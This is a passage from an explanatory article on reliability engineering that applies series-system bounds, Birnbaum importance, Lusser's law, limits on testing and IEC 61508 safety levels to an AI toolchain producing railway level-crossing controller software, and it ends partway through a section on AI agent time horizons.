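# Weakest components in safety-critical systems and AI toolchains: when one part limits how far the whole can be trusted

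## Chains, components and what it means to trust a system

Reliability engineering studies how systems fail and how often. It treats a system as a set of components and works out how the behaviour of the whole depends on each one. It matters most for safety-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, reactor protection and railway signals, whose failure can kill or injure people. A component is any part whose behaviour the result depends on, including a bolt, a sensor, a written specification, a person who checks a drawing, or a compiler (the program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run). When a system needs every one of its components, the weakest is the one least likely to work correctly, and an old argument holds that the whole can be no more reliable than that component.

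*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a deployed AI system as a combination of a model, data, software, tools, memory and human oversight. Many such systems are AI toolchains, sequences of models and ordinary software in which each stage works on the output of the one before. The stages can differ enormously in quality. For example, a compiler that has been in use for decades may compile code from a language model that gets one program in ten wrong. How far to trust the resulting software, and which stage to improve first, depend on how the failures of the stages combine.

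### A railway crossing as the running example

At level crossings, where a road crosses a railway, lights and gates warn drivers that a train is coming. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Grade Crossing Safety* (1996) requires the warning to start at least 20 seconds before a through train occupies the crossing. The gate arm must not start to fall until at least three seconds after the lights begin to flash, and it must be horizontal at least five seconds before the train arrives.

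Suppose a company builds software for a controller that does this, using a toolchain with three stages. A language model reads the written requirements and produces a formal specification, which states the required behaviour in a notation precise enough for a machine to process. A second model writes program code from the specification. A compiler then translates the code into the software that the company installs at the crossing. Given correct input, the first model produces correct output with probability 0.95, the second with probability 0.90, and the compiler with probability 0.9999. These numbers are made up for illustration, and real stages may do much better or much worse. With these numbers, the code-writing model is the weakest component.

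### Series, parallel and k-out-of-n systems

Engineers draw the structure of a system as a block diagram, with one box for each component and lines between the boxes. TU Delft's *System Reliability*, a textbook chapter for civil engineers, explains that the system works as long as a traveller can cross the diagram from left to right without meeting a broken link.

In a series system, the boxes stand in a single row, so one failed box blocks the only route. A chain under load is the standard example. The crossing toolchain is another, with a specification model, a code model and a compiler in that order. In a parallel system, the line splits into several branches with one box on each, then rejoins, so a route remains open as long as at least one box works.

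The textbook chapter *Reliability* (2002) puts this into algebra. Let Xᵢ equal 1 if component i works and 0 if it has failed. The structure function φ then equals 1 if the system works and 0 if it does not. For a series system

φ = X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ,

which a single zero is enough to bring to zero. For a parallel system

φ = 1 − (1 − X₁)(1 − X₂) … (1 − Xₙ),

which falls to zero only when every X does.

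Most real systems mix the two forms, and the mixture depends on what counts as success. The chapter's example is a stereo with a CD player, an amplifier and two speakers. If the listener needs both speakers, the diagram is four boxes in a row, but if one speaker is enough, the same hardware is drawn as two boxes in a row followed by a fork with a speaker on each branch.

"Series" therefore describes how a system responds to a failure, not how its parts are laid out. A ring of dike segments around a polder is a series system because a breach in any segment floods the land. Two valves one behind the other in a pipe form a series system if their job is to let water through, since both must open, but a parallel system if their job is to stop the water, since closing either one is enough.

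A k-out-of-n system works if at least k of its n components work. Series and parallel systems are the two extremes, with k equal to n in a series system and 1 in a parallel system. *Reliability* gives the example of a spacecraft with three identical computers that solve the same problem and vote, so that two must agree. A diagram of this system needs three branches, each with a different pair of computers in series, so each computer appears twice. If each computer works with probability 0.9 and their failures are independent, all three work with probability 0.729 and exactly two with probability 0.243, so the system works with probability 0.972. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all three computers ran the same faulty program, they would all give the same wrong answer, and the vote would not detect the error.

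### Cut sets and single points of failure

We can also describe a structure by listing the ways to break it. A cut set is a set of failures that together bring the system down, and a minimal cut set is one in which every failure is needed. In a series system, each component is a minimal cut set by itself. A parallel system has one minimal cut set, which contains all its components. For the three voting computers, the minimal cut sets are the three possible pairs. The stereo with the tolerant listener has three minimal cut sets: the CD player alone, the amplifier alone, and the two speakers together.

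A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone makes the system fail. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), a guide to diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to its causes, says that such failures are often weak links and the natural target for upgrades. It also warns about cut sets made of identical parts, such as several valves of one make, because a single manufacturing defect could disable them all. Single points of failure are serious enough that NASA requires its space systems to tolerate at least one failure without catastrophe.

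A single point of failure need not be a weak component. All three stages of the crossing toolchain are single points of failure, but the compiler is by far the least likely to go wrong.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives separate meanings to "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday English hardly distinguishes. A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong value in memory. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

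At the crossing, the first model might misread the rule about gates and write that the arm should start to fall five seconds before the train arrives, although the rule requires it to be horizontal by then. That line in the specification is a fault, and it stays dormant while the track is empty. When a train approaches, the controller computes the wrong starting time, which is an error. If the arm takes ten seconds to fall, it is still moving when the train reaches the road, which is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, since redundancy may absorb them or the system may overwrite the bad value before it matters.

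Failures spread between components in the same way. When one component delivers incorrect service, the component that relies on it receives an external fault. The bad line about the gate is a failure of the first model, and it reaches the second model as an external fault in its input. Even if the second model writes code that matches the specification and the compiler translates that code correctly, the crossing is still dangerous. The definition of service failure given by Avižienis and colleagues covers this case. A service can fail because it does not comply with its specification, or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

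Sometimes it is hard to identify a failed component. Pan and colleagues imagine a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing, although no component appears to have failed in isolation. There is no obvious way to show such a case in a block diagram where every component either works or does not.

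### Reliability, safety and trustworthiness

A system's reliability, its safety, and how much confidence the evidence about it justifies are three different things. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings.

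The railroad crossing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations show how much reliability and safety can differ. In an activation failure, the warning does not come in time, so the road looks clear to a driver when a train is coming. In a false activation, a defect sets off the warning when it is safe to cross. Each counts as one malfunction, but the rules treat them very differently. After a credible report of an activation failure, if nobody is at the crossing to warn traffic, every train must stop before the road while a crew member gets off to flag the cars. After a false activation, a train led by its locomotive may proceed through the crossing with caution at up to 15 miles per hour. The rules also require fail-safe control circuits, which means that a broken wire or a lost signal should bring the gates down. A designer who follows that principle accepts some false activations, and so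 some loss of reliability, in exchange for fewer activation failures.

A controller can also be perfectly reliable by its specification and still be unsafe. If the specification gives the wrong gate timing, the controller meets it by carrying out that timing for every train.

Trustworthiness concerns the evidence that a system is reliable. Avižienis and colleagues define a dependable system as one whose service "can justifiably be trusted", and they stress the justification. They define trust itself as accepted dependence, which may be unthinking, or even unwilling if the user has no alternative. A company can therefore trust a toolchain completely with very little reason to. Suppose two code-writing models both produce correct code with probability 0.90, but one has been tested on twenty specifications and the other on twenty thousand. They are equally reliable, but only the second has been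 tested enough to give good grounds for believing the figure.

As good grounds for trusting a system, Pan and colleagues ask for a definition of failure, the conditions under which the claim is meant to hold, and measured results for the exact configuration in use. Under the last requirement, a company that swaps in a newer model after testing must retest whatever the change affects, even if the newer model is better.

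In established safety engineering, these grounds take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that ties each claim about safety to evidence and reasoning. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of checks that support it. Verification checks that engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks that they built the right system. The crossing code would pass every test against its faulty specification, so it would pass verification even though it should fail validation. Learned components make both checks harder. Their training data in effect serve as their specification, and no data set covers every input. The National Academies add that formal proofs about their behaviour do not scale to large neural networks, so engineers must rely on testing.

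### Why average accuracy is not reliability

Tests of AI models usually report accuracy, the share of benchmark tasks the model gets right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026) argue that accuracy leaves out most of what an engineer needs to know about an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a database. They propose twelve measures under four headings. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is how well its performance holds up when a tool breaks, a data format changes or an instruction is reworded. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often and how badly it breaks the rules it works under.

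Their measure of outcome consistency illustrates this. If an agent succeeds on a task in a fraction p of its attempts, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose two agents are both 60% accurate. One always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so p is always 1 or 0 and the agent scores 1. The other succeeds in 60% of its attempts at every task and scores 0.04. An engineer can find out which tasks the first agent fails and avoid giving it those, but can't do this with the second agent because it sometimes fails at every task.

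Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one with 165 general research tasks and the other with 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each agent repeated every task five times and also faced reworded instructions and deliberately broken tools. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the research tasks. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every attempt. Most handled broken tools well, but some did worse when instructions were simply reworded. The models' average confidence came to match their average success more closely, but on the research tasks they got no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. The newest models broke rules less often. The overall reliability score deliberately excludes safety, because an average could hide a rare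 disaster among many harmless runs.

The trend should be treated with caution because it rests on two benchmarks, one of them very small, and on a single software set-up for each. The newest models tested date from mid-2026 and are no longer the best. Rabanser and colleagues also concede that their measures are not reliability in the classical sense, which would require an agreed definition of failure and a known distribution of tasks. Agents do not yet have either. An agent that fails every task every time would still be perfectly consistent. They also acknowledge that a perfectly accurate model would automatically be consistent, but no model they tested comes near perfect accuracy. Results from later models would not change the arithmetic about the two agents.

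This applies to the crossing toolchain. A success probability of 0.90 for the code-writing model could mean that one attempt in ten fails at random, whatever the specification. It could also mean that the model always fails on one kind of layout, such as crossings with two tracks, which make up a tenth of the jobs. The difference matters to a company that builds only two-track crossings, because in the second case the model would fail on every job.

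### Four views of the chain

Some argue that a system that needs all its components can never be more reliable than the weakest, so that component should be improved first. Others give more weight to the number of components, because small chances of failure accumulate along a chain and can make a system unreliable even when every part is good. Designers who rely on redundancy and checking argue that spare components and later inspection can make a system better than its worst part. Still others look for the causes of accidents in the interactions between components, each of which may have met its specification.

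## The view that the weakest component sets the ceiling

If the code-writing model in the crossing toolchain gets one job in ten wrong, the toolchain gets at least one job in ten wrong. A better specification model or compiler can't change that. This follows from the definition of a series system, and it is the starting point for people who want to improve the weakest component first.

### The proof and its two bounds

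Let Xᵢ equal 1 on a given job if stage i would do its own part correctly when handed correct input, and 0 if it would not. Let pᵢ be the share of all jobs on which it would. The structure function φ of a series system is the product of the X's, and multiplying Xᵢ by the others can turn a 1 into a 0 but never a 0 into a 1. Therefore φ ≤ Xᵢ on every job, whichever i we choose. System reliability R is the average value of φ over all jobs, and pᵢ is the average value of Xᵢ, so R ≤ pᵢ for every i. In other words,

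R ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ).

The proof makes no assumption about how the failures of different stages are related. The familiar product formula, R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, requires them to be independent, which *Reliability* assumes throughout. Two language models trained on similar text may well fail on the same jobs. The formula would then give the wrong reliability, but the system still could not be more reliable than its weakest stage.

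A floor comes from a similar argument. If all n stages work, the sum of the X's is n, and subtracting n − 1 leaves 1. If any stage fails, the sum is at most n − 1, and the subtraction leaves 0 or less. So φ is never smaller than this quantity, and taking averages gives

R ≥ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1).

Put in terms of failure, the system's chance of failing is at most the sum of its components' chances.

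For the crossing toolchain, the floor is 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.9999 − 2 = 0.8499 and the ceiling is 0.90. The toolchain reaches 0.90 if the code model would also fail on every job where the specification model or the compiler fails. It falls to 0.8499 if no two stages ever fail on the same job. With independent failures the figure is 0.8549, close to the floor, because independent failures seldom coincide. Shared weaknesses therefore don't make a series system less reliable, since they concentrate the failures on fewer jobs.

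An engineer who knows only the average reliability of n components might estimate the reliability of the whole series by raising that average to the power n. This common shortcut can give an answer above the ceiling. Todinov (2023), in *Can system reliability be predicted from average component reliabilities?*, used the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to prove that it overestimates the reliability of a series of independent components whenever their reliabilities differ. The error grows as the reliabilities spread further apart. Todinov had in mind parts such as valves of one type that come from different suppliers or differ in age. Two stages at 0.9999 and one at 0.5 have an average of 0.833, so the shortcut gives 0.579 for the chain, although the weakest stage limits it to at most 0.5.

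### Birnbaum importance

In the late 1960s the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed a way to measure how much each component matters. The Birnbaum importance of component i is the rate at which system reliability changes with that component's reliability,

Iᵢ = ∂R/∂pᵢ.

If component i fails independently of the others, its importance Iᵢ is also the probability that the others are in a state where component i determines whether the system works. In a series system, that happens only when all the others work, so Iᵢ is the product of their reliabilities, or R/pᵢ. Since R is the same for every component, the one with the smallest pᵢ has the greatest importance.

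In the crossing toolchain, again with independent failures, the importance of the code model is 0.950, that of the specification model 0.900 and that of the compiler 0.855. Raising the code model's reliability by one percentage point raises the toolchain's by 0.95 of a point, compared with 0.90 for the specification model. ReliaSoft's *RBDs and Analytical System Reliability*, part of a software company's reference manual, plots the same pattern for three components in series, where the least reliable has the steepest line but the slopes differ only slightly.

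The case for starting with the worst component is weak if we compare only slopes, but much stronger if we also count how far each component could still improve. A perfect code model would raise the toolchain's reliability by 9.5 percentage points and a perfect specification model by 4.5, whereas a perfect compiler would add less than 0.01 of a point. With a perfect code model, the ceiling would rise only to 0.95, the limit set by the specification model.

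Birnbaum importance leaves out cost. A company might find it cheaper to gain three points in the specification model than one in the code model, and it would then be right to start with the specification model, the second-worst component. Birnbaum importance also does not measure the worst component's share of all failures, which depends on how many other components there are.

### Weibull's theory of material strength

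The idea comes from a physical chain under load. If we know the strength of every link, the chain breaks at exactly the strength of its weakest one. Any load that would break a stronger link would also break the weakest, so the stronger links add no further failures and the chain is exactly as strong as the ceiling allows.

In 1939 the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull built a statistical theory of strength on this picture. Brittle materials such as glass and ceramics contain tiny flaws, and a crack that starts at one flaw can run through the whole piece. Weibull therefore treated a solid as a chain of small volumes and assumed that the solid breaks as soon as any one of them does. Suppose that a unit volume survives a stress σ with probability exp(−(σ/σ₀)ᵐ), where σ₀ sets the scale of the strength and m is larger for more uniform material. If the volumes are independent, a piece made of V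 of them survives with probability

exp(−V(σ/σ₀)ᵐ).

This explains why large pieces of a brittle material are weaker than small ones. For the same chance of survival, the stress a piece of volume V can bear is proportional to V^(−1/m). With m = 10, a piece with twice the volume bears about 7% less stress, and a piece with a thousand times the volume bears about half as much. A larger piece of the same material is more likely to contain a severe flaw. Weibull's weakest link is the worst of many random draws, so its expected strength falls as the number of draws rises.

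A physical chain is an imperfect analogy for software. Every link in the chain bears the same load, and engineers can add a margin by designing for a heavier load than they expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software usually fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, with no identifiable stress that an engineer could increase in a test. A job that the compiler fails on may be easy for the code model. The weakest component still sets a ceiling for a software chain, but there is no physical reason to expect the software chain to reach that ceiling, as a loaded chain does.

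### The least-tested component

So far each pᵢ has been known. In practice a company has test results, which support only a bound such as "this stage fails on fewer than 1% of jobs". If that is the strongest bound available for one necessary stage, evidence about the other stages cannot justify a stronger one for the whole toolchain. The stage that sets the limit may be reliable, but the company may not have tested it enough to know.

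Three hundred trials without a failure support only a failure rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. This follows from a formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, published in the same year as Littlewood and Strigini's paper. The chance of at least one failure in n independent trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the chance of failure on each trial, so the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 with n = 300 gives p = 0.0099. If the true failure rate were higher, 300 trials would pass without a failure less than one time in twenty.

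Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so n trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence. For twenty trials, the rule gives a limit of 15%, and the exact calculation gives roughly 14%. The company would need about 30,000 failure-free compilations to support the compiler's assumed rate of one failure in 10,000. One failure in 300 trials raises the supported limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

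Suppose the company replaces both models with better ones and records no failures in 300 trials of the specification model, 3,000 of the code model and 30,000 of the compiler. These results support upper limits of about 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% on their failure rates. By the floor derived above, the toolchain's failure rate is below the sum of these limits, 1.11%. Ten times as many failure-free trials of the compiler would lower this sum only to 1.101%, but ten times as many of the specification model would lower it to 0.21%. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can be only 85% confident that all three are right.

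The company could also test the toolchain from end to end. This would treat the toolchain as a single component, so 300 clean runs would again support a failure rate below 1%.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble the real jobs and that someone judges each result correctly. If none of the 300 test jobs involves a crossing with two tracks, the clean record provides no evidence about two-track crossings. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, likewise require that statistical testing draw cases at random from a distribution that matches how people will use the system, and that the test oracle, which decides whether each answer is right, be correct.

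### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

The limit becomes severe when failure could kill many people. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure from a single critical system over 30 years. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, the requirement is not excessive.

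Littlewood and Strigini asked what a long run without failure would justify. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior opinion about it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving t more hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. An observer would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

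Testing many copies of a system at once does not shorten the wait for a failure enough. Butler and Finelli considered a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, so that its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but they observed that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

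Finding and fixing bugs during the test has limits too. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, and the remaining ones take longer to find because they rarely cause failures. After the 40th failure in one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After the 130th, it was 70 times. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out takes another long run without failures.

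Engineers have other grounds for confidence, such as a good record with the same development method. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an observer who starts with no prior opinion, n successes in n projects give an expected chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project will succeed. If the crossing company's first ten controllers had all met their targets, the eleventh would have an 11/12 chance of meeting its own. The remaining 1/12 chance of missing the target is far too high for a safety-critical product. Failure-free tests of the new controller would raise confidence, but not dramatically.

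None of this shows that very reliable software cannot exist. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches that reportedly had three minutes of downtime a year before a large outage in January 1990. Their conclusion is about what anyone could justifiably claim about such a system before it has been used for years.

Butler and Finelli also worked out an exception. Testing time depends on how many inputs a system must handle correctly and how quickly testers can run them. For a system that receives ten inputs a second, each taking a tenth of a second to test, they estimated that testing would take 1.14 million years. If inputs arrived once a day and each test still took a tenth of a second, the figure would fall to 1.32 years. They set this case aside because flight controls cannot slow down their inputs. But a toolchain that produces a few controllers a year has few inputs, and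 checking a large number of practice jobs may be feasible if each check takes little effort.

Returning to the question after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that fast simulation now allowed very extensive testing. They argued that the limit then becomes the trustworthiness of the test equipment and the oracle, which judges whether each result is correct. If the oracle wrongly approves one bad result in a thousand, it is the weakest component of the evidence, and a million clean tests cannot justify a claim of one failure in a million. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had read into their first paper, because what anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence.

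Airliners do win approval, and their safety record justifies it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that approval rests mainly on close examination of the design, which gives engineers good reason to think the system has few or no faults. If they are 95% confident of this before testing starts, they can expect about 10n more hours without a failure after the first n. The company can then seek approval a year at a time. It needs only 10,000 hours of testing to be confident in the first 100,000 hours of service, and each year's experience supports the claim for the next.

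Engineers cannot easily gain that prior confidence in AI components, whose inner workings, Bloomfield and Rushby note, are too opaque for such an examination. They would therefore have better grounds for trusting the compiler than a language model, even if both had equally clean test records. This is the best reason to suspect that the models limit what the company can claim, even before anyone has measured their error rates.

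### The lowest-level rule in safety standards

Safety standards have turned the view into rules. The hardware part of the international standard IEC 61508, IEC (2010), applies to any safety-related system with at least one electrical, electronic or programmable element. The standard grades safety functions, such as shutting a valve when pressure rises, by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to the most demanding, SIL 4. For functions that act only occasionally, each level corresponds to a range of probabilities that the function will fail when needed. The range is one in 10 to one in 100 for SIL 1, and one in 100 to one in 1,000 for SIL 2.

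Lundteigen's course text *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* explains how Route 1H, one of the standard's procedures, applies to devices in series. The procedure grades a device partly by the share of its failures that either leave the system safe or are detected in time. In Lundteigen's example, one complex device with a share of 75% achieves safety integrity level (SIL) 1, and another with 95% achieves SIL 2. When both are in the same channel, a single path from input to output, the channel gets SIL 1. Lundteigen justifies this by the principle that no link is stronger than the weakest element. Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* describes a similar rule for machinery controls, in which designers work out the overall performance level of parts in series from the lowest level among them.

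IEC 61508 also limits a subsystem to the weaker of two kinds of evidence. Engineers can measure the rate at which hardware wears out, but design faults do not follow such rates. The standard therefore also gives each element a systematic capability from 1 to 4, which expresses confidence that the element is sufficiently free of design faults. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) explains that a subsystem can claim only the lower of the SIL its hardware allows and the SIL its systematic capability allows. In Reeve's example, the hardware would permit SIL 4 but the systematic capability reaches only 3, so the subsystem can claim only SIL 3. Under clauses 7.4.3.2 to 7.4.3.4 of Part 2, redundant elements that are sufficiently independent can together claim a systematic capability one grade above the lowest among them.

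These minimum rules cap the level a designer can claim for a system, but they don't show that the system reaches it. In Reeve's procedure, the designer also adds up the failure probabilities of the sensor, the logic and the final device, such as a valve, and compares the sum with the target. If each of the three would fail on one demand in 200, each is well within the range for SIL 2, but their sum is three in 200, which only meets SIL 1. A designer who looked only at the lowest component level would wrongly rate the system SIL 2.

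### How components inherit a level

Engineers also work from a hazard down to the safety integrity level (SIL) each component must meet. Lundteigen describes a tank whose outlet valve closes by mistake once a year, which could cause the tank to burst. If the owner can tolerate one such accident in 1,000 years, protection must reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. A mechanical relief valve reduces it by a factor of 10, so an electronic shutdown function must reduce it by a further factor of 100. Lundteigen assigns that function SIL 2, so its sensor, controller and valve subsystems must each meet SIL 2 as well.

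The two rules are equivalent, because the lowest of several levels is at least 2 if and only if every one of them is at least 2. An engineer who starts from the hazard therefore sets the same minimum level for every necessary component, and an assessor of the finished components checks whether the lowest level among them meets that minimum.

A component that serves several functions must meet the strictest requirement among them. Lundteigen notes that, under the related standard for the process industry, the development tools and quality assurance of a control system's manufacturer must match the highest level among the functions the system serves. The tools that produce the software therefore need scrutiny too, which tool qualification is meant to provide.

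Inheritance makes it expensive to mix critical and uncritical parts. If the warning function at the crossing had SIL 3, the train detector, the controller and the gate motor would all inherit SIL 3. A screen that shows maintenance staff the last inspection date would not, provided a fault in it could not delay the warning. If the screen's software ran on the same processor and could block the gate command, its failure could also cause an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual remedy, partitioning, in which engineers separate the critical parts from everything else and protect them, so that as little as possible needs the highest level of assurance.

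A safety integrity level (SIL) is still a poor substitute for a measured failure rate. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 had not agreed how much reliability to claim for a system built using the practices for a given level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, while Part 7 notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The lowest-level rule is sound, but the levels it compares partly reflect how carefully the components were developed.

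### Where the ceiling stops helping

The ceiling is the highest reliability the whole chain could have, and the actual figure may be much lower. For the crossing toolchain, the ceiling of 0.90 is fairly informative because the floor is only five percentage points below it. But two stages that each work with probability 0.5 have a ceiling of 0.5 and a floor of zero, so their joint reliability could be anywhere in that range. To narrow the range, an engineer has to find out how the failures overlap or test the whole chain.

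The ceiling also applies only to components that the system cannot do without. A parallel system works whenever any one of its components does, so it is at least as reliable as its best component. ReliaSoft's manual shows that when the components of a parallel system are independent, the most reliable one has the greatest effect on the system's reliability, so improving that one helps most.

Whether a component is necessary depends on the design around it. The code model sets a ceiling of 0.90 only if the company installs whatever the model writes first. If an engineer tests the code and sends faulty versions back, a correct first attempt is no longer necessary. The model and the engineer together are then the necessary component, and their combined reliability could be well above 0.90.

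## The view that the length of the chain matters more

If the company added a hundred stages to the crossing toolchain, each better than the code model, the ceiling would stay at 0.90. The toolchain would still become less reliable, because each new stage would add a chance of failure. A long chain of good components can be less reliable than a short chain with one poor component, so some engineers count a system's components before they look for the weakest.

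### Lusser's law

Lusser's law gives the reliability of a series of independent components as the product of their individual reliabilities, R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. For the crossing toolchain, this is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.9999 = 0.855, assuming that nobody checks the output of any stage. About one job in seven would go wrong, compared with one in ten if only the code model failed.

When components fail independently, the reliability of a chain is the product of their reliabilities, so a chain with at least two imperfect components is less reliable than its weakest component. If ten stages each work with probability 0.95, all ten work with probability 0.599, and about four jobs in ten fail even though no stage is worse than any other.

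| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Longest chain that works at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.006 | almost 0 | 13 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0.00004 | 68 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 692 steps |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6,931 steps |

When failures are rare, halving each step's chance of failure roughly doubles the number of steps a chain can have before it fails half the time. Raising each step's success rate from 0.99 to 0.995 would be hard to notice in a test of single steps, but it would extend the longest chain that succeeds at least half the time from 68 steps to 138.

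A longer chain is also harder to prove reliable by testing each stage separately, because the upper limits on the stages' failure rates add up. If each of twenty stages passed 300 trials without a failure, a company could claim only that the chain's failure rate is below about 20%. It could claim a rate below about 1% if the whole chain ran 300 times without a failure. End-to-end tests therefore become more valuable as a chain grows.

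If the stages don't necessarily fail independently, the bounds from the previous section show only that the ten-stage chain's reliability is between 0.5 and 0.95. Since shared weaknesses make failures overlap, Lusser's law probably somewhat underestimates the reliability of a chain of similar AI models.

Robert Lusser was a German aircraft engineer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb during the Second World War and on American missiles afterwards. His colleague Erich Pieruschka observed that, under the product rule, a system of n components that each have reliability p has reliability R = pⁿ. In a widely repeated account, the first ten V-1s all failed, engineers under Wernher von Braun strengthened the weakest parts without success, and a mathematician then explained the product rule to them. This account dates from after the war and is wrong on at least one point, because von Braun's team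 developed the army's V-2 rocket, while the V-1 was a separate air force project. Probability theorists had been multiplying the chances of independent events since the eighteenth century. The engineers' contribution was to apply the rule to machines with hundreds of parts, where intuition about weakest links is most misleading.

### When the weakest component dominates

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, −ln R = (−ln p₁) + (−ln p₂) + … + (−ln pₙ). The dominance share of component i is its part of that sum:

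Dᵢ = −ln pᵢ / Σⱼ(−ln pⱼ).

The shares add up to 100%. When p is close to 1, −ln p is close to 1 − p, the component's chance of failure, so the component's share is approximately its part of the system's total chance of failure.

In the crossing toolchain, −ln p is 0.1054 for the code model, 0.0513 for the specification model and 0.0001 for the compiler. The code model accounts for 67% of the total, the specification model for 33% and the compiler for less than 0.1%.

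A component dominates if its share is more than half, which happens exactly when its reliability is lower than the product of the others' reliabilities. Perfecting a dominant component therefore improves the whole more than perfecting all the others together, because it raises the whole's reliability to that product, while perfecting the others raises it only to the dominant component's own reliability. The code model is dominant, since perfecting it would raise the toolchain's reliability to 0.950 and perfecting both other stages would raise it only to 0.90.

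A chain with one step at 0.90 and twenty at 0.99 also has a ceiling of 0.90, but it works with probability only 0.736. The worst step is ten times as likely to fail as any other, yet its share is 34%. Making that step perfect would raise the chain's probability of working to 0.818, while making the other twenty perfect would raise it to 0.90. With only ten steps at 0.99, the worst step would still dominate, but with eleven it would not.

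The advice to start with the weakest component still holds if the company can perfect only one step of the long chain, since perfecting the worst step would add eight percentage points and perfecting any other would add less than one. The advice fails when one change can improve many steps together. If a single model carries out all twenty of the better steps, a new version that halves its failure rate would raise the chain's success rate to 0.814, almost as much as perfecting the worst step would. Removing ten of the twenty steps would have the same effect.

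Which component is weakest also depends on how an engineer divides the system. Suppose the code model works in ten equal steps, each with reliability 0.9895, which together give 0.90. If an engineer counted each step as a separate component, the specification model, at 0.95, would become the weakest, although nothing about the toolchain had changed. Dominance shares avoid part of this problem because they add up, so the ten steps still have 67% between them. An engineer who compares the shares of whole groups, such as everything that one model does, will not overlook a large source of failure just because it is divided into small parts.

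### Time horizons and the half-life of an AI agent

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, such as reading files, editing code and running tests, to finish a task. If every step had to succeed and each had the same independent chance of failing, the agent's success rate would fall with the number of steps as Lusser's law predicts.

The best-known data on this come from METR, an organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR has each model attempt each task about eight times and measures how long people need for the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The model itself may need much less or much more time for a task of that length.

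METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of what METR's tasks could measure, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). Newer models are stronger, and in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

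The philosopher Toby Ord asked what process would produce such curves. Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, uses the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next moment for something that has survived so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute that a person would need. The success rate on a task of length t is then

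S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

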